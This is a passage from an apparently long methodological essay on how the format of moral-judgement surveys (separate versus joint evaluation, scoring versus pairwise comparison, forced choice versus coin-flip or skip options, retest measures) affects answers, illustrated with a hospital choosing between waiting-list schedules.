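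| 4 | Rating or matching | Different groups | Judged better more often in matching |
| 5 | Choice or rating, against matching | The same people | Judged better more often in matching |

In a matching task, the rater sees both options with one number missing and fills in the value that would make them equally acceptable. If she says direct killing would need to save 40 people to be as acceptable as indirect killing, and it actually saves 100, her answer implies that she favours direct killing.

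Studies 2 and 5 compared answers from the same people, unlike the salary and train experiments. Even so, a reversal in the average answers doesn't imply that most of those people reversed.

In a conference poster, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2023) divided 305 people into three groups. One group rated only direct killings that saved 100 people, one rated only indirect killings that saved 5, and one rated both kinds on the same page. Higher scores meant that the act was more right. In separate evaluation, direct killing averaged 0.13 and indirect killing 1.32. In joint evaluation, the averages were 0.59 and 0.50. The change between modes was reliable (p = 0.010), which is good evidence that people stopped preferring the indirect killing when they saw both acts. But direct killing led by only 0.09 in joint evaluation,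 which is poor evidence that people came to prefer it.

Matching had a larger effect. In another experiment on the poster, 134 undergraduates answered in two sessions about two weeks apart. They favoured direct killing in 53% of pairs when they chose or rated, and in 86% when they matched the options by filling in the missing number. Choosing and matching both required the two options, so seeing an alternative can't explain the whole difference.

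Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found weaker results with less violent material. Participants rated how ethical it was to fund cancer programmes. In each pair, one programme cured more patients but left them with an unpleasant symptom, and the other cured fewer but removed the symptom. People who saw the programmes in pairs rated the more effective ones higher. People who saw them one at a time had no overall preference, so comparison created a preference but didn't reverse one. Those who saw them one at a time could remember earlier programmes, which probably reduced the difference between separate and paired ratings. Only 126 of the 249 recruits passed a comprehension check, but including the others didn't substantially change the results.

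In another of Lemli and Landy's studies, the same people answered by choice or rating in one task and by matching in another. Depending on the pair of programmes, 24–33% of answers reversed in the predicted direction, 13–22% reversed in the opposite direction, and 51–60% didn't reverse. Since some answers reversed in the opposite direction, some of the predicted reversals must also be ordinary inconsistency. Predicted reversals exceeded opposite ones by 4 to 19 percentage points.

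### Letting people answer again

*Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports three studies in which people could look back at a separate judgement and revise it, which the train experiments did not allow. The studies were a pilot with 148 people, an exploratory study with 451 and a confirmatory experiment with 1,313.

In the confirmatory experiment, all participants used a 6-point scale to judge five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. They then judged the cases again in one of three settings. One group saw the cases one at a time, as before, and a second group saw each pair on one screen. A third group also saw each pair on one screen, but first saw their earlier answers and said whether those answers were consistent with one another.

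The researchers added up the differences between a person's two answers in each of the five pairs to get an inconsistency score, which could range from 0 to 25.

| Second round | Average score, first round | Average score, second round | Average reduction per person | Inconsistent pairs that people fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One case at a time | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% | 38% |
| Both cases together | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% | 52% |
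| Both together, after the prompt | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% | 51% |

Seeing the cases together reduced inconsistency more than simply judging them again. The difference was clear but small (d = 0.27, 95% CI 0.13 to 0.40). Adding the prompt appeared to reduce inconsistency further, but this could be chance (p = 0.069), and people who received the prompt didn't fully resolve more of their inconsistent pairs than people who only saw the cases together.

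Most people were not very inconsistent at first. A score of about 5 across five pairs means an average difference of one point per pair, although 62% of pairs had some difference. Some of these differences would probably shrink on a second attempt even if people didn't reconsider their answers, because people who give an unusually high or low answer the first time tend to give a more typical one the next time. But this can't easily explain the fall in the total score, because that score also includes the pairs that started out consistent, and random changes would have pushed those apart.

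Even people who saw one case at a time became more consistent on their second attempt, so a second attempt helps without a side-by-side comparison. The inconsistency score compares a person's answers to two different cases, unlike retest disagreement in the kidney-allocation surveys, which compares answers to the same case.

### Seeing a likeness or wanting to look consistent

People's answers can become more consistent without being better considered. A person may give two cases the same score because she now sees that they are alike in every way that matters, but she may also do it because two different scores on one screen look careless, or because copying a number is easy. Her inconsistency score improves by the same amount whatever the reason.

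The results of the prompt count somewhat against the explanation that people wanted to look consistent. Asking people directly whether their answers were consistent should have increased any pressure to appear so, but it did not clearly reduce inconsistency further. *Fallible but improvable* also reports that many people acknowledged inconsistencies but left them in place, which would be odd if they cared mainly about appearances. Others became more consistent without recognising that they had been inconsistent. However, seeing two nearly identical cases on one screen may already make the experiment's purpose obvious, in which case the prompt would have added little pressure.

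Lombrozo's results are also mixed on whether people adjust their ratings to look consistent. A general wish to look consistent should have affected the deontological participants too, and their ratings hardly moved. But the order of the cases affected people who had read both, which is hard to explain if they were responding only to a likeness between the cases. It made no difference whether people stated their principles before or after judging the train cases, so they probably weren't adjusting their judgements to match those principles, though they may still have adjusted the two train ratings to match each other.

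Lemli and Landy found that people who did better on a test of analytic thinking reversed their judgements between tasks less often (r = −0.25), while those who said they trusted their intuition did so more often (r = 0.18). This fits the idea that careful thought makes judgements more consistent. Both correlations are weak, and they concern the difference between matching and the other tasks, so they may not apply to separate and joint evaluation.

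Treating two cases alike may also be a mistake. A person who would divert the train but not drop the man is consistent if she accepts the intention principle. Barak-Corren and colleagues note that few people can put this principle into words, while "save the most lives" and "do no harm" are easy to state. Someone who compares the cases and can't explain why they differ may abandon a distinction she had good reason to draw, which would make her answers easier to defend but no better.

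Joint answers also depend on which options appear together. Barak-Corren and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which Shallow and colleagues asked people to rate pushing the man, diverting the train and doing nothing. People rated doing nothing lower when diverting led to almost as many deaths as doing nothing, and rated pushing lower when diverting led to almost as few deaths as pushing. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) examines attraction effects in ethical decisions, where adding an option that is clearly worse than an existing one makes people more likely to choose that existing one. These effects vary partly because people rank the options' features differently.

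The response format can matter as much as whether people see an option alone or beside others. In *Noticing negligence or noticing numbers?*, Vazquez, Lemli and colleagues (2026) asked participants how much punishment people deserve for negligent acts. Participants' choices depended mostly on how bad the outcome was, while their ratings depended more on how negligent the person had been. In matching tasks, they gave more weight to whichever of these two factors the researchers had expressed as a number. Answers could therefore be consistent within each format but conflict between formats.

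A joint judgement is easier to call better than a separate one when there is an independent standard. Barak-Corren and colleagues describe a hiring study by Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman in which employers who judged candidates separately favoured men for mathematical tasks and women for verbal ones, while those who saw candidates together chose by performance. Most people would agree that comparison improved the decision, since the job was to perform the task, but there is no such agreed answer in the trolley cases.

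Researchers could test the two readings by mixing pairs of equivalent cases with pairs that only look equivalent. The hospital might ask raters about breaking a promise to a patient on a Monday and breaking it on a Tuesday. It could also ask about breaking a promise to a patient who had said any date would suit her and to one who had arranged for a relative to fly in. A rater who is looking for relevant similarities should give the Monday and Tuesday cases the same score but score the two patients' cases differently. If she moves the scores closer together in both pairs, she is probably just trying to be consistent.

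## Choosing how to present scenarios and collect answers

The hospital should decide how it will use people's judgements of J and S before it decides what raters see and how they respond, because different purposes call for different questions. It may have to choose one of the two settings, or check whether either is acceptable. It may want to predict how patients will feel about the schedule they get, or learn how much the public cares about promises.

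### When to show the alternative

The main argument for joint evaluation is that it lets people give weight to attributes they can't judge when they see only one option. If the hospital is about to adopt J or S, the extra 30 days are a real consequence of its decision.

Comparison can also remove the influence of considerations that shouldn't count, as it did with gender stereotypes in the hiring study by Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman. A plausible reason is that an employer who sees only one candidate has to guess what a good result looks like, and relies on a stereotype to do so. A second candidate's result is a better guide, but it wouldn't help if the two candidates were equally good.

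The main argument against showing options together is distinction bias, the tendency to see two options as more different when they are side by side than when each is seen alone. Christopher Hsee and Jiao Zhang introduced the term in 2004. For example, a shopper may pay much more for a television with a slightly sharper picture, then watch it at home with no other television to compare it to. Hsee and Zhang argued that people who compare options often overestimate how much the difference will affect their happiness later, when they live with only one of them.

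If two hospital schedules give average waits of 41 and 43 days, raters who see both will probably prefer the 41-day schedule. But a patient who waits 43 days never sees the other schedule and may be just as content. To predict how satisfied patients will be, the hospital should show each rater only one schedule. However, if two more days are enough for some patients' conditions to get worse, the difference matters even if no one notices it. Distinction bias is a good reason to distrust comparisons of how outcomes will feel, but it is a weaker reason when the outcomes matter in other ways.

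Cass Sunstein argues in *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A* that neither separate nor comparative rating is reliable in general, and that the choice should depend on the goal, such as helping consumers or preventing discrimination. He also points out that people can be manipulated either way. The designer of a schedule can hide a weakness in a figure that few people know how to judge if raters see the schedule alone, or can make a trivial advantage stand out by choosing which schedule they compare it with.

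Sunstein thinks "global evaluation", in which people see enough of the possible options to judge each one properly, would sometimes be much better but is often not feasible. Printing the usual range of waiting times beside a schedule is an easy substitute, and it doesn't make the judgement depend on a comparison with one other option.

When separate and joint ratings disagree, the hospital can check which attribute counted for more in the joint ratings and ask whether it would matter to the people affected. The joint ratings are probably the better guide if it would, and the separate ratings if raters noticed the attribute only because the two figures were next to each other.

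### What five formats record

The formats below differ in what they record and how much work they take. The last column shows what one rater would have to do to cover 50 scenarios.

| Format | What it records | What it loses | Work for 50 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating | How good or bad a scenario seems | Much of the effect of attributes that are hard to judge alone | 50 scores |
| Rating with a range or anchors | How good or bad it seems against a shared standard | Independence from whoever chose the standard | 50 scores, after someone prepares the standard |
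| Pairwise comparison | Which of two is better | How much better, and whether either is acceptable | 1,225 choices for every pair |
| Best–worst choice among four | The order of five of the six pairs in each set | The order of the middle two, and whether any is acceptable | At least 205 sets to show every pair |
| Several ratings on one screen | Order, rough distance and level | Independence from the other scenarios on the screen | 50 scores, on ten screens of five |

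Anchors are examples that show raters what particular scores mean. The hospital might describe one schedule that deserves a 2 and another that deserves a 6. This helps raters use the scale in the same way, but it also teaches them the hospital's opinions. If the schedule that deserves a 2 has two broken promises, raters will infer that promises are important. Telling raters the range of waiting times gives them facts without the hospital's judgements, though it isn't entirely neutral, because the same difference looks bigger within a narrow range.

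There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs among n scenarios, so 50 scenarios make 1,225 pairs. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, painting specialists typically took 21 to 28 seconds to compare a pair, depending on the specialist. At that pace, one person would need between seven and ten hours to compare all 1,225 pairs. The specialists took 12 to 46 seconds to score one painting, so scoring 50 would take between 10 and 38 minutes.

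A project can skip many of the pairs. Zhao and colleagues used 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs for each kind of painting, after a trial in which an AI model compared them all. The ranking from 612 of the model's comparisons was almost the same as the ranking from all 1,225 (correlation 0.986). People may be less consistent than a model, so a hospital that skips this many pairs should check the result with its own raters.

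In best–worst choice, a rater sees four scenarios, A, B, C and D, and picks the best and the worst. If she picks B as best and D as worst, then B beats the other three, and A and C both beat D. Her two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of A and C unknown. The five results aren't independent, though, since one mistake about the best scenario affects three of them. The rater also has to keep all four scenarios in mind, which is easy with short phrases but becomes hard when each scenario is a paragraph-long dilemma.

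Rating several scenarios on one screen gives more information than choosing between them. A rater who gives J a 3 and S a 2 shows that she prefers J and likes neither, while a forced choice would record only her preference for J. But each score depends partly on the other scenarios on the screen. The hospital can reduce this problem by grouping the scenarios differently for different raters. It can also include one or two of the same scenarios on every screen to see how much the scores shift.

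### Fifteen specialists score and compare

Zhao and colleagues' study is an unusually direct test of scores against comparisons because the same 15 specialists gave both. Together they gave 3,750 scores and 45,900 comparisons, covering three kinds of painting and five qualities, such as composition and use of colour.

The researchers' main measure of agreement was Kendall's W, which shows how closely several people's rankings match. To calculate it, one adds up the ranks each item received and measures how far apart the totals are. W is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking, because the totals are then as far apart as they can be, and 0 if all the totals are equal.

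Suppose three raters rank three schedules. Two rank them 1, 2, 3, and the third swaps the top two. The schedules' rank totals are 4, 5 and 9, with an average of 6. The squared distances from 6 are 4, 1 and 9, which add up to 14. If all three raters had agreed, the totals would have been 3, 6 and 9, and the squared distances would have added up to 18. W is therefore 14/18, or about 0.78.

For the paintings, W averaged 0.697 when the researchers ranked them by each specialist's scores and 0.795 when they used comparisons. Comparisons produced a higher W in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. The researchers turned each specialist's comparisons into a ranking using Elo, a rating method from chess. Under this method, a painting gains points for each win, and gains more for beating a highly rated painting.

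The comparison rankings had a large advantage, though. For each quality, a specialist scored each painting once but saw it in about 24 comparisons, so one careless comparison affected the ranking much less than one careless score. Zhao and colleagues say they also ran controls with equal numbers of judgements, but the analyses they cite for this don't equalise them. One varies how many specialists contribute to the ranking, and the other converts the scores into implied comparisons on the same 612 pairs.

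That second analysis does help, because it measures agreement on each pair instead of combining 24 comparisons into one rank. Agreement beyond what chance would produce (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement) was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for those implied by scores. Direct comparisons still produced more agreement, but the gap was smaller than the specialists' rates of unanimous agreement suggest. The five-point scale may explain some of the remaining gap, since specialists often had to give the same score to two paintings they could tell apart.

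The size of the advantage of comparisons over scores also depends on the measure of agreement. Spearman's correlation, which uses the distance between ranks, averaged 0.739 between two specialists' rankings for comparisons and 0.621 for scores. Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs the two rankings put in the same order, averaged 0.552 for comparisons and 0.532 for scores.

The specialists spent about 108 hours on all the comparisons and about 7 on all the scores, so the study supports comparing less strongly than its headline figures suggest. When the researchers split each panel of five into two groups and ranked the paintings by each group's scores, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.757, slightly higher than the 0.739 between two individual specialists' comparison rankings. Scores from two or three people therefore gave about as stable a ranking as comparisons from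 one person, in roughly a sixth of the working time. A project that can easily find more raters may do better to collect extra scores.

Comparisons also can't show whether the top-ranked painting is excellent or merely the least bad. For each type and quality, Zhao and colleagues therefore picked three to six paintings whose ratings the specialists agreed on closely, and used them as anchors to place the whole comparison ranking on the 1–5 scale. Two ranking methods then gave scores that differed by only 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without the anchors. Some of this agreement was to be expected, because the researchers had pulled both sets of scores towards the same anchors.

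The hospital could do something similar by having raters score all 50 schedules and then compare only those with similar scores. But comparing may not bring its raters closer to agreement. The painting specialists were comparing things of the same kind, had years of training, and worked from a written description of what each score meant. Raters who judge J and S have to weigh waiting against promises, with no agreed way to trade one off against the other. In the train dilemmas, people who saw both cases were more divided about diverting the train than people who saw only that case.

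### When scores are good enough

Anyone can put two scores in order, so scores can be turned into comparisons. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) used seven tasks to test whether scores therefore contain everything that direct comparisons do. For each task, the researchers recruited 100 online workers and randomly assigned them to give numbers or to compare items in pairs. Five of the tasks had correct answers, so the researchers could count how often each format put two items in the wrong order.

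| Task | Wrong order, comparing | Wrong order, from numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

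Workers made fewer errors when comparing in all five tasks. In the other two tasks, rating advertising taglines and search results, workers disagreed with one another slightly less when they compared. The researchers conclude that people don't compare two things by first giving each a number. For example, someone may know which of two journeys is longer without knowing how many miles either one covers.

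Comparing was also faster here, whereas it took the painting specialists 15 times as long as rating. The results differ mainly because the researchers asked for different numbers of comparisons. A format that takes less time per task can still take far longer overall if each item has to appear in 24 pairs.

A comparison is less likely to be wrong than a score, but it also contains less information. Shah and colleagues worked out how these two facts trade off. Suppose raters give n scores spread evenly over d scenarios, and each score has a random error with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of a scenario's average score is then

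σ² × d/n

With 50 scenarios, 500 scores and a σ of 1 point, this is 1 × 50/500 = 0.1, or a typical error of about 0.3 points.

The error from comparisons falls in the same way as n grows, but with a different multiplier, which depends on how noisy the comparisons are and how widely the scenarios differ in quality. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) also concludes that the choice between formats depends on these quantities, not on the number of scenarios or answers. If there are already enough answers, doubling their number makes both formats more accurate without changing which is better.

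The spread in quality between scenarios matters because lopsided comparisons reveal little about how large the difference is. If all 100 raters prefer one schedule to another, their votes can't show whether it is much better or enormously better. Scores can show this if the scale is wide enough to record the difference.

This theory explains what to look for but gives no usable cut-off. In the 2014 paper, the upper limit on the error from comparisons is always at least 400,000 times the lower limit. Shah and colleagues therefore advise running a small pilot in both formats on items with known answers. To illustrate this, they repeatedly sampled five workers from each format, put both sets of estimates on the same scale, and measured how far they fell from the truth.

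For distances between cities, the average squared error was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from scores. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had been about equally noisy, it was 0.358 from comparisons and 0.350 from scores. That difference is much smaller than the variation between samples, and comparisons still ordered the texts more accurately. The spelling result suggests that scores can be about as accurate as comparisons when they aren't much noisier, but it is weaker evidence that scores are ever clearly better.

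A hospital has no answer key for J and S, but it can include other pairs of schedules that do have a clear answer. If one schedule has shorter waits and fewer broken promises, raters in either format should put it first. Mistakes on these pairs give a rough estimate of how noisy each format is, though the estimate is probably too low because real trade-offs are harder.

The calculation also assumes that errors are random and cancel out, which the evaluability experiments give reason to doubt for separate scores. If nearly everyone who sees J alone gives too little weight to its 40 days, collecting more scores will make the average more precise but won't correct this bias.

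### Ties, skips and coin flips

Many surveys, such as the Moral Machine, make people choose one of two options. The Moral Machine asked people online whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued against this format because many people want the car to treat everyone equally, and the survey gave them no direct way to say so.

One possible defence of making people choose is that those with no preference will pick at random, so their answers will cancel out in the totals. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested that assumption with 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. Sixty people had to choose a patient, while another 62 could also answer "flip a coin".

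The forced group gave 751 votes (83%) to the more popular patient in each pair and 149 to the other. The group with the coin option gave 581 votes to the more popular patient and 74 to the other, and chose the coin 275 times. In this group, the more popular patient's share was 89% when the researchers ignored the coin flips and 77% when they counted each flip as half a vote for each patient. Both shares differed reliably from the forced group's 83%.

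If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the people who chose the coin would have picked the popular patient when forced. Ignoring this lean among undecided people can change the outcome. McElfresh and colleagues give an invented example in which X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 when everyone has to choose. When the same people can abstain, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5, and 7 people are undecided. Splitting the undecided votes equally makes Y the winner by 8.5 to 7.5.

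A forced choice records which way a person leans, but it can hide her view that the difference is too small to decide the case. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most flipped a coin when that was an option. A system built on the forced answers might treat one extra drink a week as a reason to deny someone a kidney, although most of the people it learned from would have given both patients the same chance. We would also expect this kind of mistake from distinction bias, since drinking is the only difference between the patients.

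The answer "flip a coin" is ambiguous. A rater may choose it because she can't decide or because she thinks a lottery is fair. She may also find the two options too similar, think both patients equally deserving, dislike both options, or want someone else to take responsibility. In a larger survey, McElfresh and colleagues tried to predict when each of 106 people would choose the coin. A rule based on similarity worked best for 29 people, one based on both patients being strong candidates for 22, and a simple neural network, which doesn't identify a reason, for 30. No single explanation fitted everyone, but each model was fitted to only 20 answers per person, so the classification of any individual is uncertain.

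The conflict rule, under which people choose the coin unless one patient is better in every respect, was not the best fit for any participant. This is some evidence against the idea that people are undecided whenever their priorities conflict. But the researchers tested only one strict version of that idea, and the kidney questions had just three attributes.

Conflict seems to matter more in moral dilemmas. In *Norm conflicts and morality*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) gave 605 people dilemmas about harming someone to benefit others. In some, saving the most people meant breaking a moral rule, while in others the rule and the outcome favoured the same choice. About half the participants had the option to skip a dilemma, and they did so more often when the rule and the outcome conflicted and when they felt torn.

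On the conflicting dilemmas, people who could skip were also more confident in the answers they gave. Among those who chose to act, the share who felt confident was 12 percentage points higher than the share who felt torn. Among people with no skip option, the two shares were about equal. Skipping removes many of the least confident answers, which raises the average even if nobody's confidence changes, so this difference doesn't show that the option made anyone surer. The uncertainty ranges for the two groups also overlap.

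The wording of the instructions can change how often people skip. In another experiment with 1,013 people, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer told one group that answering was better than skipping, and that people typically skip at most 10% of the dilemmas that leave them undecided. They told the other group that skipping was better than answering by mistake, and that people typically skip at least 25% of such dilemmas. The typical skip rate on conflicting dilemmas was 2% in the first group and 13% in the second. Because skip rates depend on the instructions as well as on how many people are torn, two projects can compare their rates only if they used the same wording.

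Raters also differ in how readily they call two options equal. Some of the painting specialists never declared a tie, while one declared ties in about a quarter of comparisons. Specialists who declared more ties tended to agree less with the others. Zhao and colleagues suspect that too many ties hide real differences in quality, but raters who can't see a difference should still be able to declare a tie.

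The hospital can avoid much of this confusion by offering separate answers for "equally good", "neither is acceptable" and "I can't decide". If two schedules are equally good, the hospital can pick the cheaper one. If neither is acceptable, it needs a third option, and if people can't decide, it may need to give them more information or time. It can still ask undecided people which way they lean, as long as it stores those answers separately from firm choices.

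Replacing the raters with language models could remove this information altogether. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to choose which patient should get a kidney or to flip a coin. The models chose the coin far less often than people did. Rewording the option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most of them. Newer models have since replaced these and may behave differently, so anyone planning to use a model as a rater should test it on questions that leave people undecided.

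### Matching the format to the purpose

| What the hospital wants to know | What raters should see | How they should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to adopt J or S | Both schedules | A choice, with separate answers for "equal", "neither" and "can't decide" |
| Whether a schedule is acceptable | One schedule, with the usual range of waiting times | A rating |
| How patients will feel about the schedule they get | One schedule per person, described as a patient would meet it | A rating |
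| How 50 schedules rank | Several at a time, in shuffled groups | Ratings, then comparisons between those with similar scores |
| How much waiting matters relative to promises | Many pairs with different trade-offs | A choice, with an option for the undecided |
| Which decisions leave people torn | Pairs in which important priorities conflict | A choice or a skip, with a reason for skipping |

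## Measuring whether a rater gives the same answer twice

A rater who scores S above J but later chooses J may simply be inconsistent, since people also change their answers when the format stays the same. To measure how much changing the format adds to this inconsistency, the hospital has to ask some questions twice in the same format and others once in each format.

### Which questions to repeat

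The hospital could pick 40 pairs of schedules and randomly choose, for each rater, which pairs to repeat in the same format and which to repeat in the other. Without random assignment, it might happen to repeat the easy pairs in one format and the hard pairs in the other. Some repeats should come later in the same session and others after a few days. When raters score schedules, the two in a pair should have other schedules between them.

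| How the question comes back | What can make the two answers differ |
|---|---|
| Same format, same session | Slips, guesses and close calls |
| Same format, later session | The same, plus changes of mood or opinion |
| Other format, same session | Slips, guesses and close calls in either format, plus the effect of the format |
| Other format, later session | All of these |

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, use the difference between the top two rows. They assume that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a block of questions but may change between blocks, so they treat any change within a block as random error. If the hospital's raters change their answers on 12% of comparisons repeated within a session and 18% of those repeated across sessions, the extra 6 percentage points probably come from something that changed between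 sessions. If the hospital changes the format after three days, it also needs same-format repeats after three days to judge the result against.

A rater who remembers her first answer can repeat it without judging the case again, which makes her look more consistent than she is. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people many times which of two patients should get a kidney. To make the repeated pairs harder to recognise, they mixed them with dozens of new pairs, swapped the patients' sides at random and shuffled the order of the facts about each patient. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave the characters in their dilemmas new names each time.

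Randomly swapping sides also exposes raters who aren't reading. A rater who always picks the left option will match all her earlier answers if the sides stay fixed, but only about half of them if the hospital shuffles the sides.

### Working out how much disagreement to expect

Suppose raters change 18% of their answers when they repeat a comparison, and scoring the schedules again reverses the order of 32% of pairs. Let e be the chance that a single answer goes against the rater's own view. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is an error, so

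retest disagreement = 2e(1 − e)

For comparisons, 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so e is 0.1. For scores, 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so e is 0.2.

When the same pair appears once in each format, the answers differ if only the comparison is wrong or only the scores are wrong. The chance of this is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. The hospital should therefore expect 26% of pairs to come out in different orders even if the format has no effect on anyone's view. Without the retest figures, it could easily mistake that 26% for an effect of the format.

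Now suppose it finds 38%. Let f be the share of pairs on which a rater's view really does differ between formats. On those pairs, the two answers match only when exactly one of them is an error, so they match 26% of the time and differ 74% of the time. Over all pairs,

0.26(1 − f) + 0.74f = 0.26 + 0.48f = 0.38

which gives f = 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. The format truly reverses a quarter of the pairs. Subtracting 26% from 38% would give only 12%, because errors hide some real reversals as well as creating false ones.

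Estimating f takes a lot of data. With 400 pairs, the 95% range around 38% runs from about 33% to 43%, which puts f between 0.15 and 0.35 even if the hospital knows the baseline exactly. If the 38% came from one rater's 50 pairs, f could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.5. The calculation is more useful for a whole panel than for deciding whether one person is sensitive to the format.

### When the baseline is wrong

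The calculation allows only two answers, J or S, but scores from 1 to 7 often tie. Dropping the tied pairs would remove many of the close calls and probably make scoring look more consistent than it is. Asking raters to break each tie avoids this.

Errors also have to be independent, and they aren't if raters remember and repeat their earlier answers. Suppose raters do this for a third of their answers within a format, but can't turn a remembered choice into separate scores. Retest disagreement falls from 18% to 12% for comparisons and from 32% to about 21% for scores, which lowers the baseline for cross-format disagreement to about 17%. If actual cross-format disagreement is still 26%, the hospital will conclude that the format truly reverses about 14% of pairs when it reverses none.

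The calculation also assumes that every pair has the same error rate within a format. Suppose that when comparing, raters get none of the first half of the pairs wrong and 24% of the second half wrong. When scoring, they get 36% of the first half wrong and 10% of the second. Retest disagreement is still about 18% and 32%, but the expected disagreement between formats is now about 33%. When the format has no effect, unequal error rates can raise the expected figure above 26% but can't lower it. Calculating the baseline separately for easy and hard pairs helps if there are enough of each.

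Errors must also be equally likely whichever option the rater prefers. Braga points out in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* that this matters for the early gambling experiments. In one common pair of bets, the first gives a 97% chance of £8 and the second a 31% chance of £32. If an inattentive person names a random price for each bet, anywhere between zero and the prize, the second bet gets the higher price 87.5% of the time. People who truly prefer the safer bet would then often appear to reverse their preference, while people who prefer the riskier one rarely would. Scores from 1 to 7 avoid this problem because both options share the same range.

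The baseline calculation comes from the gambling research. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which each person has one true preference and makes errors at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. They rejected it as an explanation of their results. Braga notes that later researchers mostly skipped such tests and relied on reversals being far more common in one direction than the other. But random error can also produce more reversals in one direction. If every hospital rater truly prefers J, and the error rates are 0.1 for choosing and 0.2 for scoring, 18% will choose J and score S higher, while 8% will do the opposite.

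Schmidt and Hey (2004), in *Are Preference Reversals Errors*, had people choose between bets on three occasions and price them on two. They classified a considerable share of the reversals as pricing errors, while errors in choosing played only a minor role. The two formats can therefore have very different error rates, so a baseline needs to include both. Noise may not explain all the reversals, however. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* found that people answered quite regularly within choices and within valuations, but that the two tasks seemed to involve very different ways of thinking.

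### Kappa, intraclass correlation and circular choices

Retest disagreement is easy to understand, but researchers often report other measures. Like Fleiss' kappa in the painting study, Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, here between two sets of answers:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs twice, picks the schedule with the shorter wait 90 times in each round, and gives the same answer for 84 pairs. Two unrelated rounds with those totals would match 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so her kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If she had picked the shorter wait only half the time in each round and still matched on 84 pairs, her kappa would be 0.68. A low kappa can therefore mean that the rater is erratic, or that nearly all the pairs had the same obvious answer. The basic version of kappa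 doesn't account for how strongly she felt about the answers she changed.

The usual measure for repeated scores is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between scenarios rather than from differences between one rater's repeated scores. If the variance between scenarios is 3 and the variance between repeats is 1, the intraclass correlation is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If the hospital drops its best and worst schedules and the variance between scenarios falls to 1, the correlation falls to 0.5, even though the rater is just as consistent. The measure also can't show which pairs changed order. Two schedules that are far apart in quality may keep their order through large changes in score, while a one-point change can reverse the order of two that are close.

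An ordinary correlation is unaffected by a uniform shift in scores. If a rater scores five schedules 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and later scores them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is 1. The version of the intraclass correlation that counts the shift as disagreement is 0.83. That version is the right one if the hospital has a cut-off, such as rejecting any schedule below 4, but the shift hardly matters if the hospital only needs a ranking.

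A rater's comparisons can also conflict when she never sees the same pair twice. She might choose J over S, S over a third schedule, T, and then T over J. These choices are circular, because no ranking of the three schedules fits them. If a rater compares every pair among n schedules and schedule i wins aᵢ times, the number of circular sets of three is

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ aᵢ(aᵢ − 1)/2

With four schedules that win 2, 2, 1 and 1 times, this gives 4 − 2 = 2.

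The count takes little extra work because it needs no repeats, but it also needs a baseline. Two of the eight possible ways to answer three comparisons are circular, so guessing would make about a quarter of the sets circular. Braga notes that random error can produce circles even when a person's real preferences are orderly. With an error rate of 0.1, it does so in 9% of sets. A rater with no circles may still be inconsistent, because they could follow one order on Monday and a different one on Thursday. Separate scores can never be circular, however careless the rater is.

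### How often people change their answers

In four studies, people answered the same questions again days later. Boerstler and colleagues had people compare kidney patients, as did Keswani and colleagues. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), each rater compared two AI-written answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had people rate dilemmas like the footbridge case.

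| Study | Format | People and timing | What counted as a change | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues | Comparison | 19 and 52 people, up to ten sessions in two weeks | An answer other than the person's usual one | 10–14% for controversial pairs, about 1% for uncontroversial ones |
| Keswani and colleagues | Comparison | 404 people, three to five sessions | An answer other than the person's usual one | 6–20%, depending on the pair |
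| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | Rating from 1 to 7 | 288 people twice and 241 of them a third time, 6–8 days apart | A rating on the other side of the midpoint | 14%, then 12% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Comparison with strength of preference | 10 people twice, three days apart | No longer preferring the same answer | 32% |

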